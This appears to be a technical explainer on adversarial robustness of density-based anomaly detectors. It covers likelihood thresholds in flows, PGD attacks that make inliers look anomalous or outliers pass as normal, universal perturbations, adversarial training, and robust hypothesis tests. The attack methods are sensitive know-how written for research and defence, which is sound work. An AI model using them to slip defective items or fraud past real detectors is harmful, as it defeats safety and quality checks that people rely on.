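# Robust likelihood models and priors as a defence for density-based anomaly detection

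## Density-based anomaly detection and the attacks it faces

Anomaly detection picks out observations that differ markedly from the norm, such as a cracked part on a production line, a fraudulent payment, or a scan that shows disease. A density-based detector uses a statistical model to estimate how densely normal examples fill each region of the space of possible inputs, and flags new inputs that fall in sparse regions. Modern detectors of this kind use neural networks, whose outputs can change a great deal when someone makes a small, deliberate change to the input. In *A Robust Likelihood Model for Novelty Detection*, Almohsen, Patel and colleagues (2023) proposed a defence they call a robust prior, which is a penalty added to the training objective to favour models whose density estimates stay stable under such changes.

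Most anomaly detectors have to be trained on normal data alone. *Deep Learning Advancements in Anomaly Detection* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that anomalies are far rarer than normal cases and often accompany failures or hazards, so labels are expensive and hard to collect. An input from the distribution of normal data is an inlier, and any other input is an outlier. Some authors distinguish outliers from anomalies and novelties, but *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) drops the distinction because essentially the same methods detect all three.

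### The threshold test

The basic procedure goes back to Bishop (1994), who in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* treated novel inputs as a source of unreliable network outputs and described a quantitative way to assess novelty. Fit a density p to the normal data, choose a threshold γ, and decide:

p(x) ≥ γ: inlier

p(x) < γ: outlier

Machine-learning researchers now use "the likelihood of x" as the standard term for p(x). In statistics, likelihood properly means a function of the model's parameters with the data fixed, as Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) note in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*.

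Setting γ means choosing a rate of false alarms. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, give the example of a threshold that leaves 95% of the normal probability mass on the inlier side, so that one normal input in twenty triggers an alarm. In practice, one scores a set of normal examples and sets γ to the 5th percentile of their likelihoods. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Almohsen and colleagues instead pick the γ that gives the best F1 score (defined below) on a validation set. This only makes sense if the validation set includes known outliers, even though the training set has none.

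Infinitely many regions contain 95% of a distribution's mass, and the data do not determine which one to choose. The density rule picks the region with the smallest volume, which amounts to a guess about where outliers occur. The rule is equivalent to a likelihood ratio test, which decides between two hypotheses by the ratio of their densities, when outliers are assumed to spread evenly over a bounded input space with constant density c. That test compares p(x)/c with a cut-off, and p(x)/c ≥ γ/c holds exactly when p(x) ≥ γ. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false-alarm rate catches more of these evenly spread outliers.

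A detector has to assume something about what outliers look like, because no detector can catch every kind. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any test based on a score of a single input, under a mild technical condition, there are outlier distributions against which the test does no better than chance, even if the score uses the true density of the normal data. For example, suppose ten outcomes are equally likely in the normal data, and a second distribution moves the probability of all ten onto one of them. The likelihood scores have the same distribution in both cases, so a likelihood threshold flags samples from the second distribution exactly as often as normal ones.

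Some methods replace the default constant density. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) reports that background statistics heavily affect the likelihood score and proposes a ratio that corrects for them. The default also depends on how the data is encoded, because a density that is constant in one coordinate system is generally not constant in another. Le Lan and Dinh show that an invertible re-encoding can arbitrarily reorder the likelihoods of inputs. Outliers can therefore receive high likelihood even without an attacker.

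### Models that supply a density

An autoencoder has an encoder network, which compresses an input to a short vector of latent variables, and a decoder network, which rebuilds the input from that vector. Almohsen and colleagues compress each 784-pixel image (28 × 28) to 16 latent variables. An autoencoder alone gives a reconstruction error, which is not a density. To get a density, their model multiplies a density for the latent variables by a density for the part of the image that the decoder fails to reproduce.

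Normalizing flows take a more direct route. A flow is an invertible network T that turns a sample u from a simple distribution, usually a multivariate normal, into a data point x = T(u). Each x has exactly one u behind it, so the change-of-variables formula gives an exact density:

log p(x) = log p_u(T⁻¹(x)) + log |det J(x)|

Here p_u is the simple density and J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of T⁻¹ at x. *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2019) explains the determinant as a correction for volume. T stretches or squeezes a small neighbourhood without changing the probability inside it, so stretching lowers the density and squeezing raises it. If T doubles each of D coordinates, the density falls by a factor of 2^D. Training adjusts T to maximise the average log-likelihood of the training examples. This relies on every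 term of the formula being differentiable, which an attacker can also exploit.

Since likelihoods of images are astronomically small numbers, people work with the negative log-likelihood (NLL), −log p(x). Higher values mean more anomalous inputs, and the threshold becomes −log γ. To compare images of different sizes, one divides the NLL by the number of values N and converts it to base 2. *Image Generation Models* (2026) gives the formula:

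bits per dimension = NLL / (N log 2)

A 32 × 32 colour image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has N = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) interprets the result as the number of bits that a compression scheme built on the model would use for each colour value.

Pixel values in digital images are whole numbers, so a continuous density can reach arbitrarily high likelihoods by placing ever sharper spikes on those numbers, as *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) points out. Adding uniform noise one grey level wide before fitting the density prevents this. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) still describes this step, called dequantization, as standard practice.

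On this scale, the constant alternative, a uniform density over 256 levels, scores exactly 8 bits per dimension. Trained models do much better. For 64 × 64 images from the ImageNet collection, *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (2024) lists 3.81 bits per dimension for the flow Glow and 3.69 for its successor Flow++. Dividing by N makes large differences in likelihood look small. The gap here is 0.12 bits per dimension, but each image has 12,288 values, so it comes to about 1,475 bits per image, or a typical likelihood ratio of 2^1475.

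### What the attacker may do

The attacker changes the input at test time, from x to x + δ, and does not alter the trained model. A perturbation budget ε limits the size of the change, so that ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. What this limit allows depends on the norm. The maximum norm (ℓ∞) caps the change to each pixel, whereas the Euclidean norm (ℓ2) caps the square root of the summed squared changes, which lets an attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1 produces a perturbation of size 0.1 in the maximum norm and 2.8 in the Euclidean norm.

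The budget also assumes that no allowed change turns an inlier into an outlier or vice versa. If the budget were large enough to redraw a 3 as an 8, a detector trained on 3s should classify the altered image as an outlier.

*Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of attack, false positive and false negative. In a false positive attack, the attacker perturbs an inlier until it looks anomalous, which overwhelms the operator with alarms or gets legitimate inputs rejected. In a false negative attack, the attacker perturbs an outlier until it passes as normal. Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019) demonstrated both on Glow in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*. With a perturbation of at most 8 in the maximum norm, they raised the NLL score of a frog photograph from 1.6 to 150. They also perturbed an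 image of random noise until its score fell to 4.2.

Anomalies hidden in the training set are a separate problem, though research on them also uses the word "robust". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes evasion attacks, which alter the inputs to a trained model, from poisoning attacks, which alter its training data. Training data can also be contaminated by accident, for instance when a machine was already wearing out while engineers recorded its "normal" behaviour.

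In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection by Robust Density Estimation*, Liu, Tan and Zhou (2022) address contamination of the training data. Their method discards the training points with the lowest estimated density at each step and constrains the network to be smooth, so that a cluster of anomalies cannot raise the estimated density around itself. They also use ε, but for the fraction of anomalies in the training data. Their guarantee covers how close training comes to the result on uncontaminated data, not the effect of a perturbation at test time.

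### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

To find a damaging δ, attackers mostly use projected gradient descent (PGD). Let s(x) be the anomaly score, here the NLL, and let y be +1 for an inlier and −1 for an outlier. Starting from the original input, the attacker repeats

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · y · sign ∇s(x_t) )

For each pixel, the gradient ∇s gives the direction in which the score rises. The attacker moves every pixel by the step size α in that direction for an inlier and in the opposite direction for an outlier. The projection Π then returns the result to the allowed set, which under the maximum norm means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid pixel range. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes this two-sided attack, with an attacker who has full access to the network, the score function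 and the true label.

Almohsen and colleagues write the step using the gradient of the likelihood itself, without the sign function and always with a plus sign. This raises the likelihood, as needed to attack an outlier, but attacking an inlier requires a minus sign. The gradients of p and log p point in the same direction, since ∇log p = ∇p / p, but using the logarithm avoids numbers too small for a computer to represent.

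PGD is a local search. When it succeeds, the detector is vulnerable at that input. When it fails, a better attack may still exist.

Adversarial training builds the attack into the fitting of the model. Pope and colleagues credit the method to Madry and coauthors (2018), who developed it for classifiers. For a model with parameters θ and a loss L, the objective is

min over θ of E( max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

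where E is the average over the training data. The inner maximisation finds the worst perturbation of each example against the current model, usually with several PGD steps. The outer minimisation then updates the parameters on the perturbed examples, and the two alternate until training ends. Each update therefore costs several extra passes through the network.

For a density model the natural choice of L is the NLL, but this covers only half of the threat. Because the training set contains only inliers, the procedure teaches the model to keep the likelihood high around them but not to keep it low around outliers. The model can partly satisfy the objective by spreading its density outwards, which lets more outliers pass as normal. *PatchGuard* (2025) identifies the lack of anomalies in training as a main obstacle to robust detection and generates pseudo-anomalies close to the normal data.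 Any defence that works in both directions needs some substitute for real outliers, which reintroduces the assumption about where outliers lie.

### What "prior" means here

The robust prior of Almohsen and colleagues is a term in the training loss, which compares the likelihoods of synthetic outliers and inliers after worst-case perturbation. They give it a weight of 0.001. The name comes from a standard correspondence between penalties and Bayesian statistics. Suppose that training minimises

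−log p(data | θ) + λR(θ)

where R is the penalty and λ its weight. Minimising this sum is the same as maximising its negative exponential,

p(data | θ) × exp(−λR(θ))

By Bayes' rule, a model's posterior probability is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it assigns to the data. The penalty therefore acts as a prior proportional to exp(−λR(θ)), so a model with a larger penalty is less plausible before the data are observed.

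The robust prior corresponds only loosely to a Bayesian prior. Almohsen and colleagues add it to a loss that combines several objectives, rather than a plain NLL. They also compute the penalty from the training examples, whereas a Bayesian prior is fixed before the data are seen. It is safest to treat the robust prior as an explicit preference for some models over others.

The robust prior differs from several other things called a "prior". Some authors use the word for the simple density p_u of a flow, or for the density over an autoencoder's latent variables. Papamakarios and colleagues advise against this usage for flows, because x completely determines u, so u is not latent. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* describes the constant density of outliers as an "uninformative prior" on anomalies. In everyday statistics, the prior probability of an anomaly is its base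 rate, the share of outliers among all inputs. This base rate matters a good deal for interpreting the results.

### Reading AUROC and F1

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen inlier scores as more normal than a randomly chosen outlier. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. A strong attack can push AUROC below 0.5, which means that outliers usually score as more normal than inliers. AUROC does not depend on the share of outliers in the test set or require a threshold. Because it ignores the threshold, it can stay at 1 even when an attack makes the deployed detector reject every normal input. This happens if the attack pushes every inlier's score below the threshold γ but leaves it above every outlier's score.

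F1 does depend on the threshold. With inliers as the positive class, precision is the share of accepted inputs that really are inliers, recall is the share of inliers that the detector accepts, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A detector that accepts every input has a recall of 1 and, if a fraction π of the test inputs are outliers, a precision of 1 − π. Its F1 score is therefore 2(1 − π)/(2 − π), which looks respectable even though the detector finds no outliers. The table lists this score beside those that Almohsen and colleagues report on MNIST for the local outlier factor, a classical method that compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours.

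| Share of outliers | F1 when accepting everything | F1 of the local outlier factor on MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.947 | 0.92 |
| 20% | 0.889 | 0.83 |
| 30% | 0.824 | 0.72 |
| 40% | 0.750 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.667 | 0.55 |

The classical method scores lower than the trivial one in every row, including the first, where its 0.92 would otherwise look good. An F1 of 0.95 is a strong result when 50% of the data are outliers, but it means almost nothing when only 10% are.

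## How small perturbations change a likelihood score

A Gaussian is the simplest density for which one can calculate the most damaging perturbation exactly. Pope and colleagues did this in 2019 for linear flows, which always produce a Gaussian because they multiply a normally distributed sample by a matrix and add a shift. The result also helps explain how deep flows behave under attack.

### The worst perturbation for a Gaussian

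Let μ be the mean and Σ the covariance matrix. Apart from a constant that does not depend on x,

log p(x) = −½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The attacker looks for the δ that lowers this value most, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε in the Euclidean norm. The problem is easiest in the eigenbasis of Σ, the set of perpendicular axes along which the data vary without correlation. Write Σ = UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are the axes and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the variance λ_i along each one. In these coordinates the perturbation is d = Uᵀδ, and the step from x to the mean is c = Uᵀ(μ − x). (The theorem in the main text of the paper misprints c. The appendix has this definition.) The attacker then maximises

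½ × the sum over i of (d_i − c_i)² / λ_i

while keeping the sum of the d_i² at or below ε². Moving further from the mean always lowers the likelihood, so the best attack spends the whole budget. A Lagrange multiplier η for the budget gives the solution:

d_i = c_i / (1 − ηλ_i)

Here λ_min is the smallest variance, and η is the number above 1/λ_min for which the d_i² add up to ε². Exactly one such η exists whenever x is off-centre along the narrowest axis. Because ηλ_i is greater than 1, each d_i has the opposite sign to c_i, so the attacker pushes x away from the mean along every axis where it is already off-centre. The denominator is closest to zero on the narrowest axis, which therefore gets a disproportionate share of the budget. For a very small budget, η is very large and d_i becomes proportional to −c_i/λ_i, which is the gradient of the NLL, so a plain gradient step is then optimal.

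The worst perturbation can be found without a multiplier in two special cases. If the covariance is spherical, with the same variance σ² in every direction, the worst perturbation points directly away from the mean. For a point at distance r from the mean, it lowers the log-likelihood by (2rε + ε²)/(2σ²). If x is exactly at the mean, c and the gradient are both zero. The worst perturbation then moves x a distance ε along the narrowest axis, in either direction, and lowers the log-likelihood by ε²/(2λ_min).

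Consider a Gaussian with variance 1 along one axis and 0.01 along another. Moving a point 0.3 from the mean along the wide axis lowers the log-likelihood by 0.09/2 = 0.045 nats (units of the natural logarithm), so the density drops by about 4%. The same move along the narrow axis lowers the log-likelihood by 0.09/0.02 = 4.5 nats, which divides the density by about 90.

If the point is instead at (1, 0.1), one standard deviation from the mean on each axis, pushing it 0.3 directly away from the mean lowers its log-likelihood by 0.69 nats. The formula gives a perturbation of about (0.008, 0.300), almost entirely along the narrow axis, which lowers the log-likelihood by 7.5 nats.

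The attacker does not need to see the input. The fixed perturbation that lowers the likelihood score most, on average over all inliers, is again a shift of ε along the narrowest axis. This is because the inliers lie evenly on both sides of the mean, so the terms that depend on their position cancel.

### Why densities of images are fragile

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have almost the same brightness. If two neighbours each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.99, their covariance matrix has eigenvalues 1.99 and 0.01. The larger eigenvalue is the variance in the direction where both pixels brighten together, and the smaller is the variance in the direction where one brightens while the other darkens. A photograph has thousands of such pairs, so it has many low-variance directions, and small changes along them produce grain that people hardly notice.

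A fall in log-likelihood matters more when the scores of inliers vary less. For a Gaussian over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the log-likelihoods of inliers have a standard deviation of √(3072/2), or about 39 nats, whatever the covariance. A threshold that accepts 95% of inliers lies roughly 64 nats below the average. If every direction has variance 1, a typical inlier is about 55 from the mean, and the worst shift of length 0.3 lowers its log-likelihood by about 17 nats, which leaves most inliers above the threshold. But if a single direction has variance 0.0001, the worst shift of length 0.3 along it lowers the log-likelihood by at least 450 nats and puts practically every inlier below the threshold.

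Random noise rarely points in that direction. A random shift of length 0.3 in the same Gaussian lowers the log-likelihood by 0.2 nats on average, because the shift is spread over all 3,072 directions. Someone who tests a detector only with random noise could easily conclude that it is stable.

The simple density of a deep flow is usually Gaussian, although the flow's density in pixel space is not. Wherever the flow squeezes a direction, its inverse T⁻¹ stretches it, so a small change to the image becomes a large change in u. In *Multi-Scale Architectures Matter*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2022) trace the problem to two common components. The affine coupling layer multiplies some of the values by factors that a network computes from the others, and it has no overall limit on how much it can magnify a change. The factor-out layer splits off some of the latent values early and scores them under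 a distribution whose mean and standard deviation a network predicts from the rest. Their bound on the effect of a perturbation grows quickly as the predicted standard deviation shrinks, much as 1/λ grows in the Gaussian case.

### Attacks on normally trained flows

Pope and colleagues tested this on two deep flows, RealNVP and its successor Glow. They used PGD with 32 or 40 steps and limited the maximum norm of the perturbation, measured on the 0–255 pixel scale. A budget of ε = 1 therefore lets the attacker change each colour value by at most 1.

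On CIFAR-10 that was enough to raise Glow's average NLL from 3.4 to 6.3 bits per dimension, an increase of about 8,900 bits per image. At ε = 4 the NLL reached 320. A uniform density scores 8, so Glow rated these slightly altered photographs as far less likely than a uniform density would. At ε = 8 the NLL was 2.0 million, but the paper warns that Glow's NLL on CIFAR-10 is unstable at budgets of 8 and above, so the figure is best read as "very large" rather than as a precise value. On LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes, the NLL rose from 2.4 to 27.0 at ε = 8. The size of the increase therefore varies a great deal with the data, though 27.0 would still exceed any sensible threshold.

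The same paper describes RealNVP as extremely sensitive too. It also reports that training flows on attacked images makes them much more robust. The sensitivity findings are about flows from 2019 and may reflect something peculiar to two models.

Xia and colleagues repeated the test on more flows, with 10 steps of PGD. They studied file compression, where the NLL is the length of the compressed file, but the attack is the same. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in bits per dimension. IDF-C is a continuous version of a flow designed for compression.

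| Model | Clean | Random noise, ε = 1 | PGD, ε = 1 | PGD, ε = 2 | PGD, ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 3.39 | 4.21 | 6.60 | 14.12 | 25.31 |
| RealNVP | 3.53 | 4.35 | 6.82 | 7.47 | 8.14 |
| Flow++ | 3.21 | 4.06 | 6.69 | 9.83 | 10.99 |
| Residual Flow | 3.12 | 4.03 | 5.62 | 7.02 | 8.12 |
| IDF-C | 3.30 | 4.13 | 6.51 | 7.62 | 15.90 |

Glow's score of 6.60 at ε = 1 is close to the 6.3 reported in 2019. Random noise with the same budget raises the score by less than 1 bit per dimension in every row, while PGD raises it by 2.5 to 3.5. The models differ much more at larger budgets, where RealNVP and Residual Flow only just exceed the 8 bits per dimension of a uniform density. The Flow++ row deserves less weight because Xia and colleagues had to train that model with small batches and stopped before it converged.

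The danger is greater than these numbers show, because PGD can get stuck. Xia and colleagues also tried a version that keeps refocusing on whichever part of the flow is failing fastest. It raised Glow's score to 7.62 at ε = 1 and 17.54 at ε = 2. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, it raised Glow's score from 2.12 to 71.23 at ε = 3.

They also checked whether a perturbation made for one image works on others, as the Gaussian calculation suggests. They computed a perturbation for a random test image, added it to all the rest, and repeated this twenty times. The flow they attacked compresses unperturbed CIFAR-10 images by a factor of 2.41. With a budget of one grey level and ordinary PGD, the shared perturbation cut this to 1.53, compared with 1.39 for perturbations computed separately for each image. An attacker could therefore prepare a perturbation in advance and achieve most of the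 reduction without computing a gradient for every input.

### Newer density models

Autoregressive models, which predict each pixel value from the previous ones, and diffusion models, which learn to remove Gaussian noise from images, are alternatives to flows. In *Autoregressive Generative Modeling with Noise Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Li and Kluger (2022) tested both kinds without an attacker. They randomly raised or lowered every colour value by one grey level and measured the NLL again. On CIFAR-10, the NLL rose from 2.92 to 4.01 bits per dimension for PixelCNN++, an autoregressive model. It rose from 2.49 to 3.97 for VDM and from 2.90 to 3.99 for ScoreFlow, both diffusion models.

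Some of this rise is correct. A coin flip for every colour value adds at most 1 bit of real randomness per value, so even an ideal model fitted to the noisy images could need up to 1 bit more per value to describe them. VDM's rise of 1.48 is larger than that. More importantly, the models all end up at about 4 bits per dimension, however good they were on clean images. PixelCNN++ and the later Sparse Transformer differ by 0.12 bits per dimension on clean images, but by only 0.02 when noise changes half the values. Li and Kluger conclude that much of the recent progress in likelihood comes from modelling the least significant bit. Better fits of this kind make the narrow directions narrower, which makes a detector more vulnerable to attack.

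For diffusion models there is a reason to expect some resistance to deliberate attacks. Their exact likelihood is expensive to compute, so people usually work with a lower bound on it, which has the form

log p(x) ≥ constant − the sum over t of w_t · E‖h(x + σ_t n, σ_t) − x‖²

where n is random Gaussian noise, σ_t is one of several noise levels, w_t is its weight and h is the network's guess at the clean image. The network only ever receives x buried in noise, and a δ much smaller than σ_t barely changes what it receives. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, use this averaging to prove a limit on how fast a classifier built from such scores can change. The argument is weakest at the lowest noise levels, which hide the least and also tend to carry the largest weights. Their theorem is about telling classes apart, too. It does not establish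 that a threshold on a single likelihood is safe.

An attacker can still target the likelihood of a diffusion model. *Adversarial Example Does Good* (2023) searches for small perturbations that minimise the probability such a model assigns to an image, to stop the model from imitating painters. Because this probability is impractical to compute, the method optimises a surrogate based on sampled noisy versions of the image. This is the same as the attack on inliers, but the paper does not establish how many bits per dimension an attacker can add. The evidence on how diffusion likelihoods respond to random noise is therefore much stronger than the evidence on worst-case attacks.

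### Making an outlier look normal

Pope and colleagues also tested the reverse attack, in which an outlier has to pass as normal. They started from random noise, to which a good density model should assign a very low likelihood. *Shaping Useful Noise* (2026) supports this premise. It scored synthetic images under a density model trained on ImageNet and found that the noise-like ones shifted towards low probability. Pope and colleagues' attack took 100 steps of PGD and reached 4.2 bits per dimension under Glow, not far above the 3.4 of real CIFAR-10 photographs.

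Whether 4.2 would pass depends on the threshold, which in turn depends on how much likelihood varies among real images. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, found that an image's probability depends strongly on its content. A threshold loose enough to accept unusual but genuine photographs leaves more room for a disguised outlier.

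The Gaussian shows why the reverse attack is harder when the outlier is as extreme as noise. Suppose there are 100 directions, each with variance 0.01. A typical inlier lies at a distance of about 1 from the mean, and a threshold that accepts 95% of inliers lies at about 1.1, so moving the inlier outwards by little more than 0.1 causes a false alarm. A noise image that is off by 1 in every direction lies at a distance of 10, and the attacker has to move it by 8.9 before the detector accepts it. Breaking one regularity of the data is enough to ruin an inlier, but disguising noise requires repairing nearly all of them. The log-likelihood also has a maximum at the mean but no lower bound, which is why the forward attack can produce scores in the millions and the reverse attack cannot produce anything comparable.

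Noise is an unusually difficult starting point for the reverse attack, though. A good product with a small scratch may start just outside the threshold, in which case the reverse attack needs as small a perturbation as the forward one. Some outliers need no attack, because a flow can rate them above its own training data if they lie closer to the peak of the density in the low-variance directions that dominate the likelihood (*Machine Learning*, 2025).

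The two attacks also have different consequences. A score of 6 and a score of 2 million set off the same alarm, so most of the increase in the forward attack does not help the attacker. An operator can see the alarm and inspect the rejected item. The reverse attack only has to bring the score just below the alarm level, and if it succeeds, no alarm prompts an operator to inspect the item.

In *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*, Cao, Lin and Chen (2024) attacked factory-inspection detectors in both directions at once. They used MVTec AD, a benchmark of photographs of 15 kinds of objects and surfaces, and allowed PGD to change each colour value by at most 2 out of 255. The average AUROC of two flow-based detectors fell sharply, from 0.960 to 0 for CFlow and from 0.985 to 0.023 for FastFlow.

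These flows model features that a pretrained network extracts from the photographs, not the pixels, so part of the weakness may lie in the feature network. Detectors without a flow did no better. The AUROC of SPADE, which compares features with their nearest neighbours in the training set, fell from 0.854 to 0. Cao and colleagues perturbed inliers and outliers together, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from raising inlier scores and how much from lowering outlier scores. Raising every inlier's score above every outlier's would bring the AUROC to 0 even if the detector still flagged every defective part.

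## The best likelihood ratio test when inputs may be perturbed

Suppose the inlier density p₀ and the outlier density p₁ are both known. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, flagging x whenever p₁(x)/p₀(x) exceeds a cut-off t catches at least as many outliers as any other rule with the same false-alarm rate. To see why, let R be the region that this test flags. Each unit of inlier probability comes with more than t units of outlier probability inside R, and at most t outside it. Any other region with the same share of inliers replaces part of R with an outside part of equal inlier probability, so it cannot catch more outliers.

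The lemma assumes that inputs come from p₀ or p₁. Inputs altered by an attacker follow other densities, which depend on the test because the attacker looks for its weak points, so there is no fixed ratio for the lemma to apply to. Even without an attacker, the performance of likelihood ratio tests may fall rapidly when the true distributions differ only moderately from the assumed ones, according to *Robust hypothesis testing with a relative entropy tolerance* (2007). The usual remedy is a minimax test, which minimises the worst-case error rate over the distributions the designer allows for.

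### Huber's clipped ratio

Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, worked out the first such test for a batch of independent observations. The ordinary test multiplies their likelihood ratios, so a single ratio close to zero or infinity can override all the rest. Huber replaced each hypothesis by a set of distributions in which a small fraction ρ of the data may come from anywhere:

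(1 − ρ)P_j + ρH, for any distribution H

He then looked for a least favourable pair, with one distribution from each set. A ratio test between these two makes its errors most often when the data come from the pair itself, so its error rates on the pair are a guarantee for everything else in the sets. Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, give the densities as

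q₀(x) = (1 − ρ) p₀(x) where p₁(x)/p₀(x) < c″, and (1 − ρ) p₁(x)/c″ elsewhere

q₁(x) = (1 − ρ) p₁(x) where p₁(x)/p₀(x) > c′, and (1 − ρ) c′ p₀(x) elsewhere

The adversary adds inliers exactly where observations look most like outliers, and adds just enough to hold the ratio at c″. The second line does the same in the other direction. Since each density must integrate to 1, ρ determines both constants. The best test then uses the clipped ratio

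q₁(x)/q₀(x) = max(c′, min(c″, p₁(x)/p₀(x)))

For example, two normal distributions with variance 1 and means −1 and 1 have likelihood ratio e^(2x) at x. With ρ = 5%, the equations give c″ ≈ 6.6 and c′ ≈ 0.15. An observation at x = 5 multiplies the ordinary statistic by about 22,000 but the clipped one by only 6.6, so two strong observations favouring the other distribution outweigh it.

Not every kind of set has a least favourable pair. The kinds that do include Huber's contamination sets and sets based on total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event), according to *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (Gül, 2026). Sets based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure of difference, do not have one. A test can also fail if it is designed for slightly too little contamination.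 *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) constructs distributions on three outcomes for which the sum of such a test's two error rates approaches 1 as the sample grows, which is no better than guessing.

If a detector judges one input at a time and its cut-off lies between c′ and c″, the clipped test makes the same decisions as the ordinary one, because clipping never reverses the order of two ratios.

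Huber's adversary is also wrong for this problem, because it replaces a few observations with arbitrary values, whereas an attacker with a perturbation budget changes every input a little. Suppose the inliers have variance 0.01 along some direction and the attacker shifts all of them by 0.3 along it. The total variation distance between the old and new distributions is 0.87. Total variation sets large enough to contain this attack are unusable, because two such sets of radius 0.5 or more always overlap, whatever distributions they are centred on, and no test can reliably tell overlapping sets apart.

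### Limiting how far probability can move

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one into the other, so it takes account of how far inputs move. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* (Xie, Gao and Xie, 2021) starts from a training sample for each hypothesis and allows every distribution within Wasserstein distance θ of that sample. The paper is mainly concerned with small samples, which leave gaps where real data could still fall. Huber's formulas fail here because the likelihood ratio is zero or infinite at every training point that only one sample contains.

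Xie and colleagues show that a least favourable pair exists on the training points alone, so a finite convex optimisation can find it. The optimisation moves probability mass between the points to maximise the overlap of the two distributions, which is the smaller of the two probabilities at each point, summed over all points. This overlap equals the sum of the best test's two error rates.

In their small example, the first hypothesis has one training point at −2, the second has points at 1 and 3, and θ is 1 for both. The least favourable pair is:

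| Point | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.43 |

The overlap is 0.29 + 0.28 + 0.03 = 0.60, although the original samples don't overlap. The probabilities are equal at the point 1, where the best test accepts the first hypothesis with probability 0.4. If that point moves to 2, further from −2, this acceptance probability drops to 0.2.

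An average limit allows much larger individual moves than a per-input budget of the same size. With an average of 1, an adversary can leave 90% of the inputs alone and move the rest by 10. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, show that a per-input budget corresponds to the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which limits the furthest move instead of the average one. They prove that the lowest achievable error against an attacker with such a budget equals the error of the best ordinary test on the pair of distributions within the two limits that is hardest to tell apart. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) explains that these two distributions can be read as the optimal attacks.

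In the example, an attacker with a per-input budget of 1 can move −2 only as far as −1, and 1 only as far as 0. Inputs from the two hypotheses therefore can't be made to coincide, so a perfect test exists. Under the average limit, the best test's error rates add up to 0.60. A test built for the average limit also protects against a per-input attacker with the same budget, but it can be far too conservative.

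The radius that Xie and colleagues recommend shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of samples and d the number of dimensions. For MNIST images, with d = 784, increasing n from 1 to 60,000 shrinks that factor by only 1.4%. Their method is therefore better suited to data with few dimensions than to raw images.

For finite data, we can also directly calculate a limit on how well any test could do. If a 3 and a 7 lie within 2ε of each other, the attacker can turn both into the same image, and every test gets at least one of them wrong. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) matched as many such pairs as possible among 2,000 images of each class, with no image used twice. If there are k pairs, every test errs on at least k of the 4,000 images. Adversarially trained networks had higher error than this bound, and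 the gap grew with ε.

### Two Gaussians and a bounded attacker

The minimax test has an explicit formula for two Gaussians. An input X is either μ or −μ, with equal probability, plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 in each coordinate. The attacker knows whether the mean is μ or −μ and may change every coordinate by up to ε. The log-likelihood ratio is 2μᵀX, so the ordinary test decides by the sign of μᵀX. Without an attack, its error rate is Q(‖μ‖), where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z.

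Now consider any linear test that decides by the sign of wᵀX. The best attack moves every coordinate by ε against its weight, which lowers the signal by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖w‖₁. The error rate becomes

Q( (wᵀμ − ε‖w‖₁) / ‖w‖ )

To find the best weights, suppose that every μ_i is positive (if not, flip the sign of that coordinate). The weights should then not be negative, and the numerator is the sum of w_i(μ_i − ε). A coordinate with μ_i below ε can only reduce this sum, so its weight should be zero. For the remaining coordinates, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the ratio is largest when w_i is proportional to μ_i − ε. In general,

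w_i = g_ε(μ_i) = sign(μ_i) · max(0, |μ_i| − ε)

This function is called a soft threshold because it sets small values to zero and shrinks the others by ε. The error rate under attack is Q(‖g_ε(μ)‖).

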